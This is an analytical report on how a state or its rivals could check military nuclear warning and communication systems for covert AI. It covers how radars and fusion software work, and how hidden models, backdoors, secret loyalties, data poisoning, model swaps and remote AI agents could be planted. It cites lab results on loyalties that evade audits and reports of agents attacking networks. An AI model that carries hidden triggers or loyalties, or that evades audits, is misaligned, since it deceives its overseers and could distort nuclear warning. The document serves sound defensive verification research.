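# Verifying that military warning and communication systems contain no hidden AI

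## Military warning and communication systems, and the AI already in them

Armed forces learn of an attack through a chain of radars, satellites, computers and communication links, and send orders back through a similar chain. More and more of that chain runs on software, and some of the software is artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that do work people used to do, such as deciding whether a radar echo is a missile. A covert AI system is an AI model, or a hidden behaviour of a declared model, that operates in a warning or communication system without the knowledge of people entitled to know about it.

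A military that buys its equipment from many suppliers may want to confirm that its own systems contain no covert AI. A state that has agreed with a rival on where AI may be used may want to confirm the same about the rival's systems. Nobody has publicly documented an advanced AI hidden in a warning system. The concern is based on compromises of other equipment, laboratory work with tampered models, and reasoning about what an attacker or a cheating state could do.

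The warning chain of the American nuclear forces is unusually well described. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, summed up the purpose of NC3 as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic, and knowing when to stop.

### From sensor to decision

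If a country launched a ballistic missile at the United States, the current missile-warning satellites would probably detect it first, according to *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026). These satellites carry infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a rocket engine. Some minutes later, the missile would come into view of ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which cover the short routes over the Arctic.

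A radar needs computers to find a missile in the signals it receives. It sends out pulses and records the energy that comes back, much of it from noise, weather, aircraft and satellites. A computer called a signal processor picks out the echoes that look like solid objects. Tracking software then joins successive echoes into a path and uses the path to estimate the object's speed and where it will come down. Some radars, such as the transportable AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar, also run algorithms that separate a warhead from the other objects around it.

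Next, the system automatically generates an alert if the processed data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). In the United States, it does so only if at least two independent sensors, typically a satellite and a radar, have detected the threat.

Two false alarms show why anyone would want the two-sensor rule. A training tape in 1979 and a single faulty computer chip in 1980 produced false warnings of a Soviet attack, and nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert each time. Both errors arose in computers downstream of the sensors, which did not fail. It is hard to tell from public documents how strictly the rule applies today. Hays calls it a mandate, but the Defense Department guidance he quotes only describes the benefits of a second source, and he also says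 that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

Secure channels carry the alert to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Fusion software matches satellite detections with radar tracks of the same object and filters out apparent threats that the other sensors do not support. The officers on duty therefore see data that several programs have already processed. They discuss it in a series of conferences over secure lines, first to assess the warning, then to coordinate a response if the evidence grows stronger, and finally to oversee the sending of orders. An intercontinental missile leaves perhaps 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves only a few.

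People can still overrule the machines in that time. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the best-known case, from 1983, when a computerised Soviet warning system showed an American launch. The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the warning false and decided not to alert his superiors.

If the president orders a strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps near him. The command centre and Strategic Command then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code, and send it over several paths at once: ordinary military radio, protected satellites, and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas to reach submarines. Saltini and colleagues list pre-programmed software systems that compose the authenticated message once a human has decided.

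At least four programs handle a warning before it reaches a person: the signal processor's software, the tracker, the alert threshold and the fusion software. Nobody has time to redo their work by hand. An error or a deliberate change in any of them could reach the commander as a symbol that looks like any other on the screen.

### A large network of mixed age

Some estimates put American NC3 at more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 of them. He adds that even this count leaves out many sensors and networks that belong to no nuclear programme but still feed information into one. Most NC3 systems also do ordinary military work. For example, the protected satellites that would carry a nuclear order carry conventional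 traffic most of the time.

The amount of equipment that inspectors would have to check varies among nuclear states. Russia, like the United States, runs a sprawling network from the Cold War. China has a simpler network with less old hardware, and India and Pakistan concentrate control in a few centres close to the political leadership.

The American network mixes equipment from very different decades. Engineers began work on the first of the big Arctic radars in 1957, and later engineers refitted them with digital signal processing. The president's airborne command post is a converted Boeing 747-200. Much of the older equipment is analogue, meaning that its circuits handle a signal as a varying voltage without turning it into numbers for a program. That limits some kinds of cyberattack. According to Hays, the danger is growing where old equipment connects to new digital components.

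Modernisation mainly replaces analogue parts with digital ones, so it almost always adds software. It also tends to add suppliers. The Air Force's space programmes now favour quick purchasing, commercial partners and large amounts of software. One of them, FORGE, is rebuilding the ground stations that process data from the next missile-warning satellites. Another, Evolved Strategic Satcom, should replace the present protected communication satellites by the 2030s, and its modular design makes components easier to swap. Missile tracking is moving from a few large satellites to many smaller ones in several orbits. Each of these changes is likely to increase the number of parts, versions and vendors that an inspector would have to account for.

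The traditional safeguard is certification, a formal process to show that a system does exactly what its designers intended and adds no error or weakness to the nuclear chain. It suits a closed system fully controlled by one programme. The current missile-warning satellites have been certified. Many of the newer distributed systems have not, even though their data may contribute to a nuclear warning. According to Hays, the military is deploying these systems faster than anyone is working out how to certify them.

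### Models, weights, inference and firmware

Software that people call AI comes in two broad kinds. The older kind follows rules that a person wrote. For example, a programmer might write a rule that raises an alert when an object climbs above a certain height at more than a certain speed. Anyone with access to the program can read the rule, and the same input always gives the same output.

Machine learning replaces the written rule with numbers that a computer has worked out from examples. The result is a model. A very small model for the same job might compute

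score = (w₁ × speed) + (w₂ × altitude) + (w₃ × size)

and report a missile whenever the score passes a set value. The three w's are the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. In training, a computer adjusts them over many recorded examples until the answers come out right. Large neural networks stack up vast numbers of such sums, with simple non-linear steps in between, and may have billions of weights. Inference means running the finished model on new data to obtain an output. It takes far less computing than training did, so a model that somebody trained in a large data centre can run on modest equipment at a radar.

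The difference between the two kinds matters for inspection. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that someone can read every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to establish why training produced those values. An inspector who finds a file of weights has found a model, but does not yet know everything the model will do.

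Firmware is low-level software stored in a device to start and operate its hardware. A radar contains a lot of it. A circuit board, a network switch and even a power supply may each have their own, often written by the part's maker rather than the firm that sold the radar. Firmware runs underneath the programs that operators see, and most operators never have a reason to look at it.

### AI in warning, fusion and communications

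Rule-based software has the longest history in these systems. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count it as AI and report that missile-warning systems rely on it to identify a launch and calculate its trajectory before human operators validate the result. Planners preferred it because they could predict and check its reasoning.

Machine learning has been added to these systems mostly to sort and combine data. NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, uses a tool named Pathfinder to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Those data used to be stored in separate systems. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce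 false tracks. In the newest plan, from September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

There is less to report on communications. The Evolved Strategic Satcom design allows for AI that might one day manage connections, respond to threats and spot faults. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in a new naval data link, but they infer this from official statements about priorities, and the manufacturer does not mention AI.

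Observers disagree about how far AI has been integrated into NC3. Saltini and her co-authors think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is probably over definitions, since an author who counts rule-based software as AI will find it in NC3 going back decades. Still, neither claim is convincing as it stands. The evidence for the first includes agreements that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those agreements concern research, not warning systems. The second is hard to reconcile with Cotton's March 2025 testimony about adopting machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. The public record shows a stated intention to adopt AI, several programmes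 at the edges of NC3, and no confirmed use of a large modern model in its core.

Shanahan also regards AI in neighbouring systems as almost certain, and warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know it is shaping what they see. One example is Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision programme that *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists as deployed. A military that wants to search its systems for hidden AI needs a list of the AI it installed itself, such as Maven. Shanahan's call for a full study of these indirect influences suggests that no complete list exists.

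### The commitments on human control

In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes, France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans involved and in control for any action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decision about using nuclear weapons. The working paper does not mention AI. The US State Department put nearly the same sentence into a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

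In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. The US Congress stated as policy, in section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that a launch requires positive human action. Strategic Command promised in March 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions.

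These texts protect human control of the decision, but none of them bars AI from the equipment that supplies information for it. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper and in Strategic Command's promise extends them towards the warning chain, but requires only that humans remain involved. A state could run a trained model in the signal processor, the tracker and the fusion centre, put an officer in front of the final display, and claim to have kept all these commitments. Keating doubts that the officer is much protection, and cites a CNN report of September 2026 about false AI-derived intelligence during the war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes human launch authority as a broad political principle that states have yet to turn into operational safeguards.

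### Two verifiers and an invented radar site

Owner assurance is a state's checking of its own systems for anything planted by others. The state's engineers may inspect any part of a system. They can open cabinets, send a circuit board to a laboratory, question contractors and return to look again, but they face practical limits. A contractor may hold the source code for a component, or may have bought a chip whose full design only the chipmaker knows. Secrecy inside the government also hinders the search. Several organisations share responsibility for American NC3, and the detailed certification rules are classified, so few people can see the whole system. But everyone involved, apart from a possible insider, wants the search to succeed.

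In treaty verification, one state checks that another is keeping an agreed rule. The inspectors of a warning radar may come from the country it watches. The host has legitimate reasons to keep them away from most of the radar, because a rival who learns how it recognises a missile also learns something about how to fool it. The inspectors will probably see only the rooms the host has agreed to show, for an agreed number of hours, with instruments the host has approved, after the host has had time to prepare. They also cannot count on the host's help in finding anything, since they suspect the host.

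The two verifiers are also looking for somewhat different things. An owner wants to find only AI it did not buy, while a rival may object to AI that the owner installed on purpose. If a third country planted a model in the radar, the owner would have a serious security breach but would not have violated any commitment.

An invented radar site will make the methods easier to compare. The site covers one stretch of sky. Its antenna and receivers feed a signal processor, which passes echoes to tracking software. An encrypted link carries the finished tracks to a fusion centre, which combines them with reports from other sensors. Together, these parts contain 200 replaceable electronic units, the boards and boxes that a technician can swap: 90 in the antenna and receivers, 40 in the signal processor, 20 in the tracking computers, 15 in the link and 35 in the fusion centre. (This number is unrelated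 to the estimate of 200 systems in American NC3.) Every unit contains firmware. The tracking software includes one trained model, which distinguishes missiles from aircraft and debris. The owner has declared this model and states that it does only its declared job and that nothing else at the site runs a model.

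## What a covert AI system is and how one could be put in place

The owner's claim about the invented radar site would be false if somebody had added a second model, tampered with the declared one, or connected the site to an AI running elsewhere. An inspector would have to look for each of these in a different place.

Each of them would count as a covert AI system if people entitled to know about it were unaware of it, even if nobody intended harm. When an owner checks its own radar, those people are the officials responsible for the site. When a treaty partner checks it, they are the partner's inspectors, but only as far as the agreement gives them a right to be told.

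### Malicious code without AI

A program can damage a warning system without using AI. A few lines added to the site's tracking software could delete every track that arrives from one direction after a certain date. Such code follows rules its author wrote, so it falls outside the definition of a covert AI system. It is still the right comparison for a hidden model, because an attacker has little reason to plant a model if a simpler program can do the same work.

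A hidden model might be better than simpler code at recognising the right moment to act without an outside signal, adapting when operators change something, and producing false data that look real. The first ability matters most in isolated equipment. A warning computer with no internet connection cannot receive an order from a distant attacker, so a program planted there has to detect the right moment itself.

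Ordinary code can already do some of this. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, contained no AI. It acted only when it found the equipment it was built to target, and it showed the plant's operators recorded readings from normal operation while it did the damage. A recording would work less well in a radar, because operators would see yesterday's weather and airliners in the wrong places. A generative model could in principle show the day's real flights and weather without the missile, but a program that simply deleted the missile's track would get the same result with much less effort. A fake attack does not require AI either, since a training tape produced one by accident in 1979. AI is therefore likely to help most where the attacker cannot predict the circumstances, for example in a crisis when operators change settings and compare notes with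 other sites.

### An undeclared model

An undeclared model is a complete second model that the site's records do not list. It could run on spare capacity in the tracking computers, or on an extra processor inside a unit that looks unchanged from outside. It could process the same echoes as the declared software and alter nothing until the pattern of tracks resembled a real attack.

Nobody has publicly documented a hidden AI model in a military system. Engineers routinely run small trained models on cheap processors, and the declared model already recognises patterns in radar data, so a hidden model could probably do so too. It is conjecture that a hidden model could judge that a political crisis was under way, or invent a radar picture consistent with data from other sensors. A model with those abilities would be much larger than a simple classifier and would leave a bigger physical trace.

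### A declared model with a backdoor

An attacker could instead alter the model the owner already knows about. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI in American government and industry, divide such attacks into two types. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, while subversion makes it work for the attacker. They expect performance tests to reveal most sabotage. If the radar's model began to miss one in ten missiles of every kind, a routine test with recorded launches would probably show the drop. A subverted model could pass the same test and fail only in the situation the attacker cares about. The two types overlap in practice. A model that misses a single rare kind of missile has become worse at its job, but a test will show this only if it includes that kind.

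A backdoor is the simplest kind of subversion that is hard to find. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a phrase in a text or a mark in an image. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works properly until it detects a particular marker on the battlefield and then fails to engage. In the radar, the trigger might be an unusual pattern of echoes that makes the model label a missile as debris.

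Researchers have built many backdoored models in the laboratory, but nobody has shown a backdoor in the model of an operational warning system. A backdoor would be less autonomous than an undeclared model might be, since somebody usually has to present the trigger. But the trigger can enter through the radar's antenna, so the attacker needs no network connection. AI mainly makes the sabotage harder to find. An inspector who read the software would find no line of code that ignores a missile, because the weights used to recognise missiles also encode the exception.

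### A declared model with a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to serve a hidden party across many situations, without a trigger. The model would have to recognize on its own when a situation mattered to that party, work out what would help, and avoid giving itself away. This would combine all three advantages over ordinary code. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the most severe long-term threat, but they judge that the models of early 2026 lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for it. They add that the same tampering could produce a crude bias in a weak model and deliberate scheming in a strong one. If they are right, the threat could grow as models improve, even if attackers' methods stay the same.

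The closest laboratory result lies between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models learned to encourage users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held views that pointed that way. Each version did so in about 70% of new test conversations that met this condition, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet it and at most 1% of conversations where a different politician stood to gain. In ordinary conversation, the altered models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

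A model can therefore learn to act on a fairly flexible condition that no fixed phrase could capture. The loyalty covered only one politician and one kind of conversation, and it failed to appear in three out of ten cases. It also took much more training than a plain backdoor in the same experiment. These results do not demonstrate a model that plans on behalf of a foreign government.

A model's size and task also limit what it could be loyal to. The declared model at the radar site receives no information about countries or crises, so it could contain a backdoor but could hardly be loyal to anyone. A loyalty would be more plausible in the fusion centre if the owner installed a large language model to summarise reports for the officers on duty.

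### An AI agent outside the system

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. An attacker could run one on their own machines and have it operate inside the radar's computers remotely, for example by logging in with a stolen password. An inspector who took apart all 200 electronic units would find no model, only logins and commands that resembled a technician's. The agent would still meet the definition, because it would be operating in the system without the owner's knowledge.

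AI agents have already broken into ordinary networks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do most of the work in trying to break into about thirty organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. A CNN report from autumn 2026, carried by Scripps News, mentions multiple cases of agents that went out of control and attacked governments and companies. A system's owner might therefore have to deal with an agent that no enemy sent.

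These cases show that agents can adapt to what they find in a network, which ordinary implants do badly. No public example involves an isolated military warning network. A remote agent also depends on outside contact, so if the owner cuts the connection, the agent can do nothing more unless it has already left something behind.

### Adaptive filters

Radar engineers were using programs that adjust themselves to data long before the present interest in AI. One common example sets the level at which the signal processor treats an echo as real. Rain and waves also reflect radar energy, so a fixed level would flood the tracker with false echoes in a storm. The processor therefore measures the average power around each point and computes

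threshold = k × (average power nearby)

An engineer chooses k once to fix the rate of false alarms, and the threshold then rises and falls with the weather. More elaborate filters cancel jamming by adjusting a set of weights after every measurement:

new weight = old weight + (step size × error × input)

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this rule in 1960 and used it to train an early neural network. If AI meant any program that sets its parameters from data, a large share of the world's radars would contain AI.

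A system's owner does not have to decide whether self-adjusting filters count as AI, because the filters appear in the design documents and so are not covert. Treaty partners would have to agree on a definition. They might exempt a filter that adjusts itself only to a physical quantity such as background noise, and count as AI any model that learned categories such as "missile" from examples. A cheating state could try to pass off a small classifier as a filter, so inspectors would probably want a list of the filters as well.

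### A supplier who can change the model

A company that supplies a model may be able to alter it after delivery. In 2026, American courts considered this possibility in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

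In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one version of the designation illegal, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version by two votes to one. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can read, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. It was enough for the majority that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

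The two rulings contradict each other less than they appear to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the law in the California case concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and requires no malice. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

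Nobody in these cases produced evidence of a hidden behaviour in Claude. The disputed restrictions were written into a contract, although the appeals court noted that the model had more than once declined tasks that government users wanted done. A restriction that the owner knows about is not covert, though it can be a serious operational problem. An update can introduce a covert AI system, but the ability to send updates is not itself one. The model becomes covert only when an update gives it a behaviour that the owner does not know about. At the radar site, an inspection therefore applies only to the version of the model that the inspectors examined.

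### AI that only one side knows about

A treaty might require two states to list the AI in their warning systems. If one state then installed a second model in its fusion centre and entered it only in its own records, its engineers would find no unrecorded AI, but the model would be a covert AI system to the rival's inspectors.

Without such a treaty, the rival has no right to know about the model, which is an ordinary military secret. No current public commitment on nuclear weapons and AI creates that right.

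### An error that looks like sabotage

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which military readers are used to trusting. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment.

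Nothing in the account suggests tampering. But an enemy who wanted a clash between the United States and China could have planted the same false report. Officials could not have told from the report's contents whether it was an error or sabotage. They would have needed evidence about its cause, such as records of what the analyst typed, the data the chatbot drew on, and an examination of the model itself.

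The case also comes close to meeting the definition of a covert AI system. Officials were about to act on the report when they learned that AI had helped produce it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If nobody had approved it for this work, a well-meaning analyst had brought an undeclared model into the intelligence chain. An owner who searches for planted AI may well find unapproved tools like this first.

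### Compromised suppliers, chips and firmware

A state that wants to cheat on a treaty can have its own technicians install a hidden model, while an outside attacker must first gain access to the system. The public cases of compromised equipment show which routes states have used or have been suspected of using, though none of these cases involves AI in warning systems.

The best-documented case of tampering with government communications equipment happened through the manufacturer. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The American CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, drawing largely on an internal CIA history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss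 intelligence had known since 1993. Argentina grew suspicious during the Falklands War of 1982 but kept buying after the company reassured it. Many customers had the rigged machines for years and never found the weakness.

Evidence for an attack through chip manufacture is much weaker. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to detect or stop them. In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that someone had built a remote "kill switch" into chips in the Syrian radars. No government has confirmed this. Other accounts attribute the radars' failure to jamming or an intrusion into the air-defence network.

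Hardware trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuitry, exist in laboratories. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan described one that a single chip factory employee could in principle insert. This kind of trojan works like a switch and is far too small to contain a model that recognises missiles. It would be more useful for letting an attacker into a computer with room for such a model.

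Altered firmware could also be used to put a covert AI system in place. Internal US National Security Agency documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 onwards describe staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing altered firmware, and sending it on. The evidence is good because the documents are the agency's own and include photographs. Reinstalling a device's ordinary software may not remove the altered firmware.

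Chinese-made telephone equipment near American missile bases is a less certain case. CNN reported in July 2022 that the FBI had investigated Huawei equipment on mobile phone towers in the rural Midwest and concluded that the equipment could capture and disrupt military communications, including those of Strategic Command. Huawei denied this, and no public evidence shows that anyone used the equipment that way. The towers belonged to civilian phone companies, so a search limited to military property would have missed them.

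### Software updates

Software updates can deliver malicious code even to owners who follow every rule. In 2020 investigators found that attackers had inserted malicious code into an update for Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers received the update. The attackers selected a much smaller number of them for further intrusion, including several US federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

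The update carried a valid digital signature because the attackers had altered the software before the company signed it. The signature confirmed who sent the update, but not that its contents were safe. An altered model could reach the radar site the same way, inside a routine improvement to the tracking software.

### Training data

An attacker can compromise an AI system through its training data, a route that conventional software does not have. In this attack, called data poisoning, the attacker slips harmful examples into the data and may never touch the finished model or the computers used to train it. ExecutiveGov mentions a military version, in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles appear in the images used to train a target-recognition system.

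Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, so that poisoning a large model, which learns from more text, would take more documents than poisoning a small one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The largest learned from more than twenty times as much text as a standard run of the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and trained 72 models, running each combination three times to allow for chance.

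The test used a harmless backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and respond normally otherwise. One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably produce this backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had seen, and the amount of clean text made almost no difference. The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

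Anthropic, which took part in the study, says nobody yet knows whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviours. Earlier work found that behaviours such as writing insecure code were harder to plant than producing gibberish. ExecutiveGov therefore goes too far in reporting that 250 documents can affect a language model "of any size", as do Banerjee and Aarne in thinking the result suggests this. Attackers also have to make the backdoor survive later training and get their documents into the training data, which Anthropic regards as a greater obstacle than the number of documents.

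At least one case has been reported outside a controlled experiment. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories to influence DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could afterwards get past the model's safety restrictions. This was one person's demonstration, and it changed the behaviour of a public chatbot, not a military system.

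The radar's classifier would be harder to reach by this route. It learned from recorded echoes held by the owner and its contractors, and nobody can add to those by publishing a web page. An attacker would probably need an insider or access to the archive. But a rival can influence the recordings to some extent, because its missile tests supply many of them. A language model in the fusion centre would be more exposed. The Pentagon already gives its staff access to commercial models, whose makers train them on large amounts of public text.

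### Model supply

An attacker could also leave the training alone and replace the finished model with a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about crude changes to the weights, which tend to damage performance visibly. They recommend comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum wouldn't help if the supplier had delivered a model that was already poisoned, much as Crypto AG sold machines that were already rigged. No case of a swapped model in a military system has become public.

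Checking the file also misses changes made to a model while it is running, as a demonstration in 2026 showed. Eclypsium, an American hardware security company, altered a running model's weights through the hardware of its server. In one test, this greatly increased the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The change took less than a minute, and a user would have noticed nothing. According to Scripps News, the attack requires access to particular components on the server's network and works only if the operator has turned off certain protections. The chipmaker Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of these possibilities and that strong memory protection can prevent them. Two independent experts found the work credible. So far it is a laboratory result from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, but it gives inspectors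 a reason to check the model in memory as well as the stored copy.

### Insiders and network intrusion

Insiders can use any of these routes and may know which checks to avoid. Insiders are especially important in the later stages of training because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, most of the data used then are private and may receive less scrutiny than text from the internet. The clearest public example involving AI is minor. In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model, but it denied reports of very large losses. By its account this was sabotage, and there was no suggestion that the intern had tried to make the model serve anyone.

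An attacker without an insider or influence over a supplier can try to break in through the network. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that a group they call Volt Typhoon, which they link to the Chinese state, had broken into the computers of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies any involvement. The intruders had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years. They relied largely on stolen accounts and tools already on the computers, so there was little added software to find.

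## Why a hidden program is harder to detect than a weapons test

Seismologists can detect a sizeable underground nuclear explosion within hours from another continent. Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical evidence of this kind, but a covert AI system produces very little of it. Even people who own and run a network can fail to detect intruders for years, as Volt Typhoon's victims did.

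### Detecting a nuclear test from outside

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Nine more states must ratify it before it enters into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* gives the planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of these 337 facilities. The stations use four methods:

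| Method | Stations | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air, below human hearing |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles or gases |

Seismic stations do most of the work for underground tests. The ground is never still, so a computer has to pick a real signal out of constant background noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the standard method, which compares two averages:

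ratio = average signal over a short period ÷ average signal over a much longer period

If the ratio passes a set value, the computer records a signal. In theory, a station's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors grouped there, so 16 sensors can pick up a signal four times fainter than one can. Computers in Vienna then use the arrival times at several stations to work out where and when the event happened.

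Analysts have to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so it tends to produce strong compression waves and weak shear waves. But a large chemical explosion produces the same kind of waves. Radioactive gas that seeps up through the rock is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear.

The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, when the network was only about 60% complete. Most estimates put the explosion below one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. According to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, more than twenty seismic stations detected it, including one in South America. Member states received an automatic estimate of its time, place and size in under two hours. Analysts later narrowed the location to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that the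 treaty would allow inspectors to search.

Two weeks after the explosion, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, measured a raised level of the radioactive gas xenon-133. Wind calculations showed that the gas could have come from North Korea. Detecting it was partly luck, since only ten of the forty planned gas stations were running and CTBTO notes that none was close to the test. North Korea had also announced the test six days in advance, so analysts knew to look. But they needed no help or permission from North Korea to detect the test, and the network detected all five of the country's later declared tests.

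### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

Verifying some treaty rules requires closer inspection. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. Both missiles travelled on trucks and came from the same factory at Votkinsk.

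Accounts differ on how similar the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls them externally identical, while The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger. The second account better fits the Americans' fear, described in FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, that a closed SS-25 launch canister might contain an SS-20.

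The SS-25 had one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 had three. Warheads give off fast neutrons, which pass through canister walls, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. After long discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons. The Americans took reference measurements at a special inspection in the summer of 1989 and compared later readings with them. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the missiles.

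The inspectors could therefore answer the treaty's question without opening the canister, and they learned little else about the missile.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An underground test sends out seismic waves that stations in other countries can detect. A hidden AI model in a warning radar's tracking computers uses electricity and causes faint radio emissions, but so does every other program on them. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a sensor beside a machine might detect from its emissions that its software had changed. He considers the emissions too garbled to show which program is running. An inspector outside the site would learn even less from them.

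Inspectors also have no reference measurement for a harmful model. Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue that existing treaty checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. The nearest equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Fujimoto and Benz judge that its methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reaches a similar conclusion. Inspectors could not check the weights of the radar's declared model against an agreed value that would indicate a backdoor.

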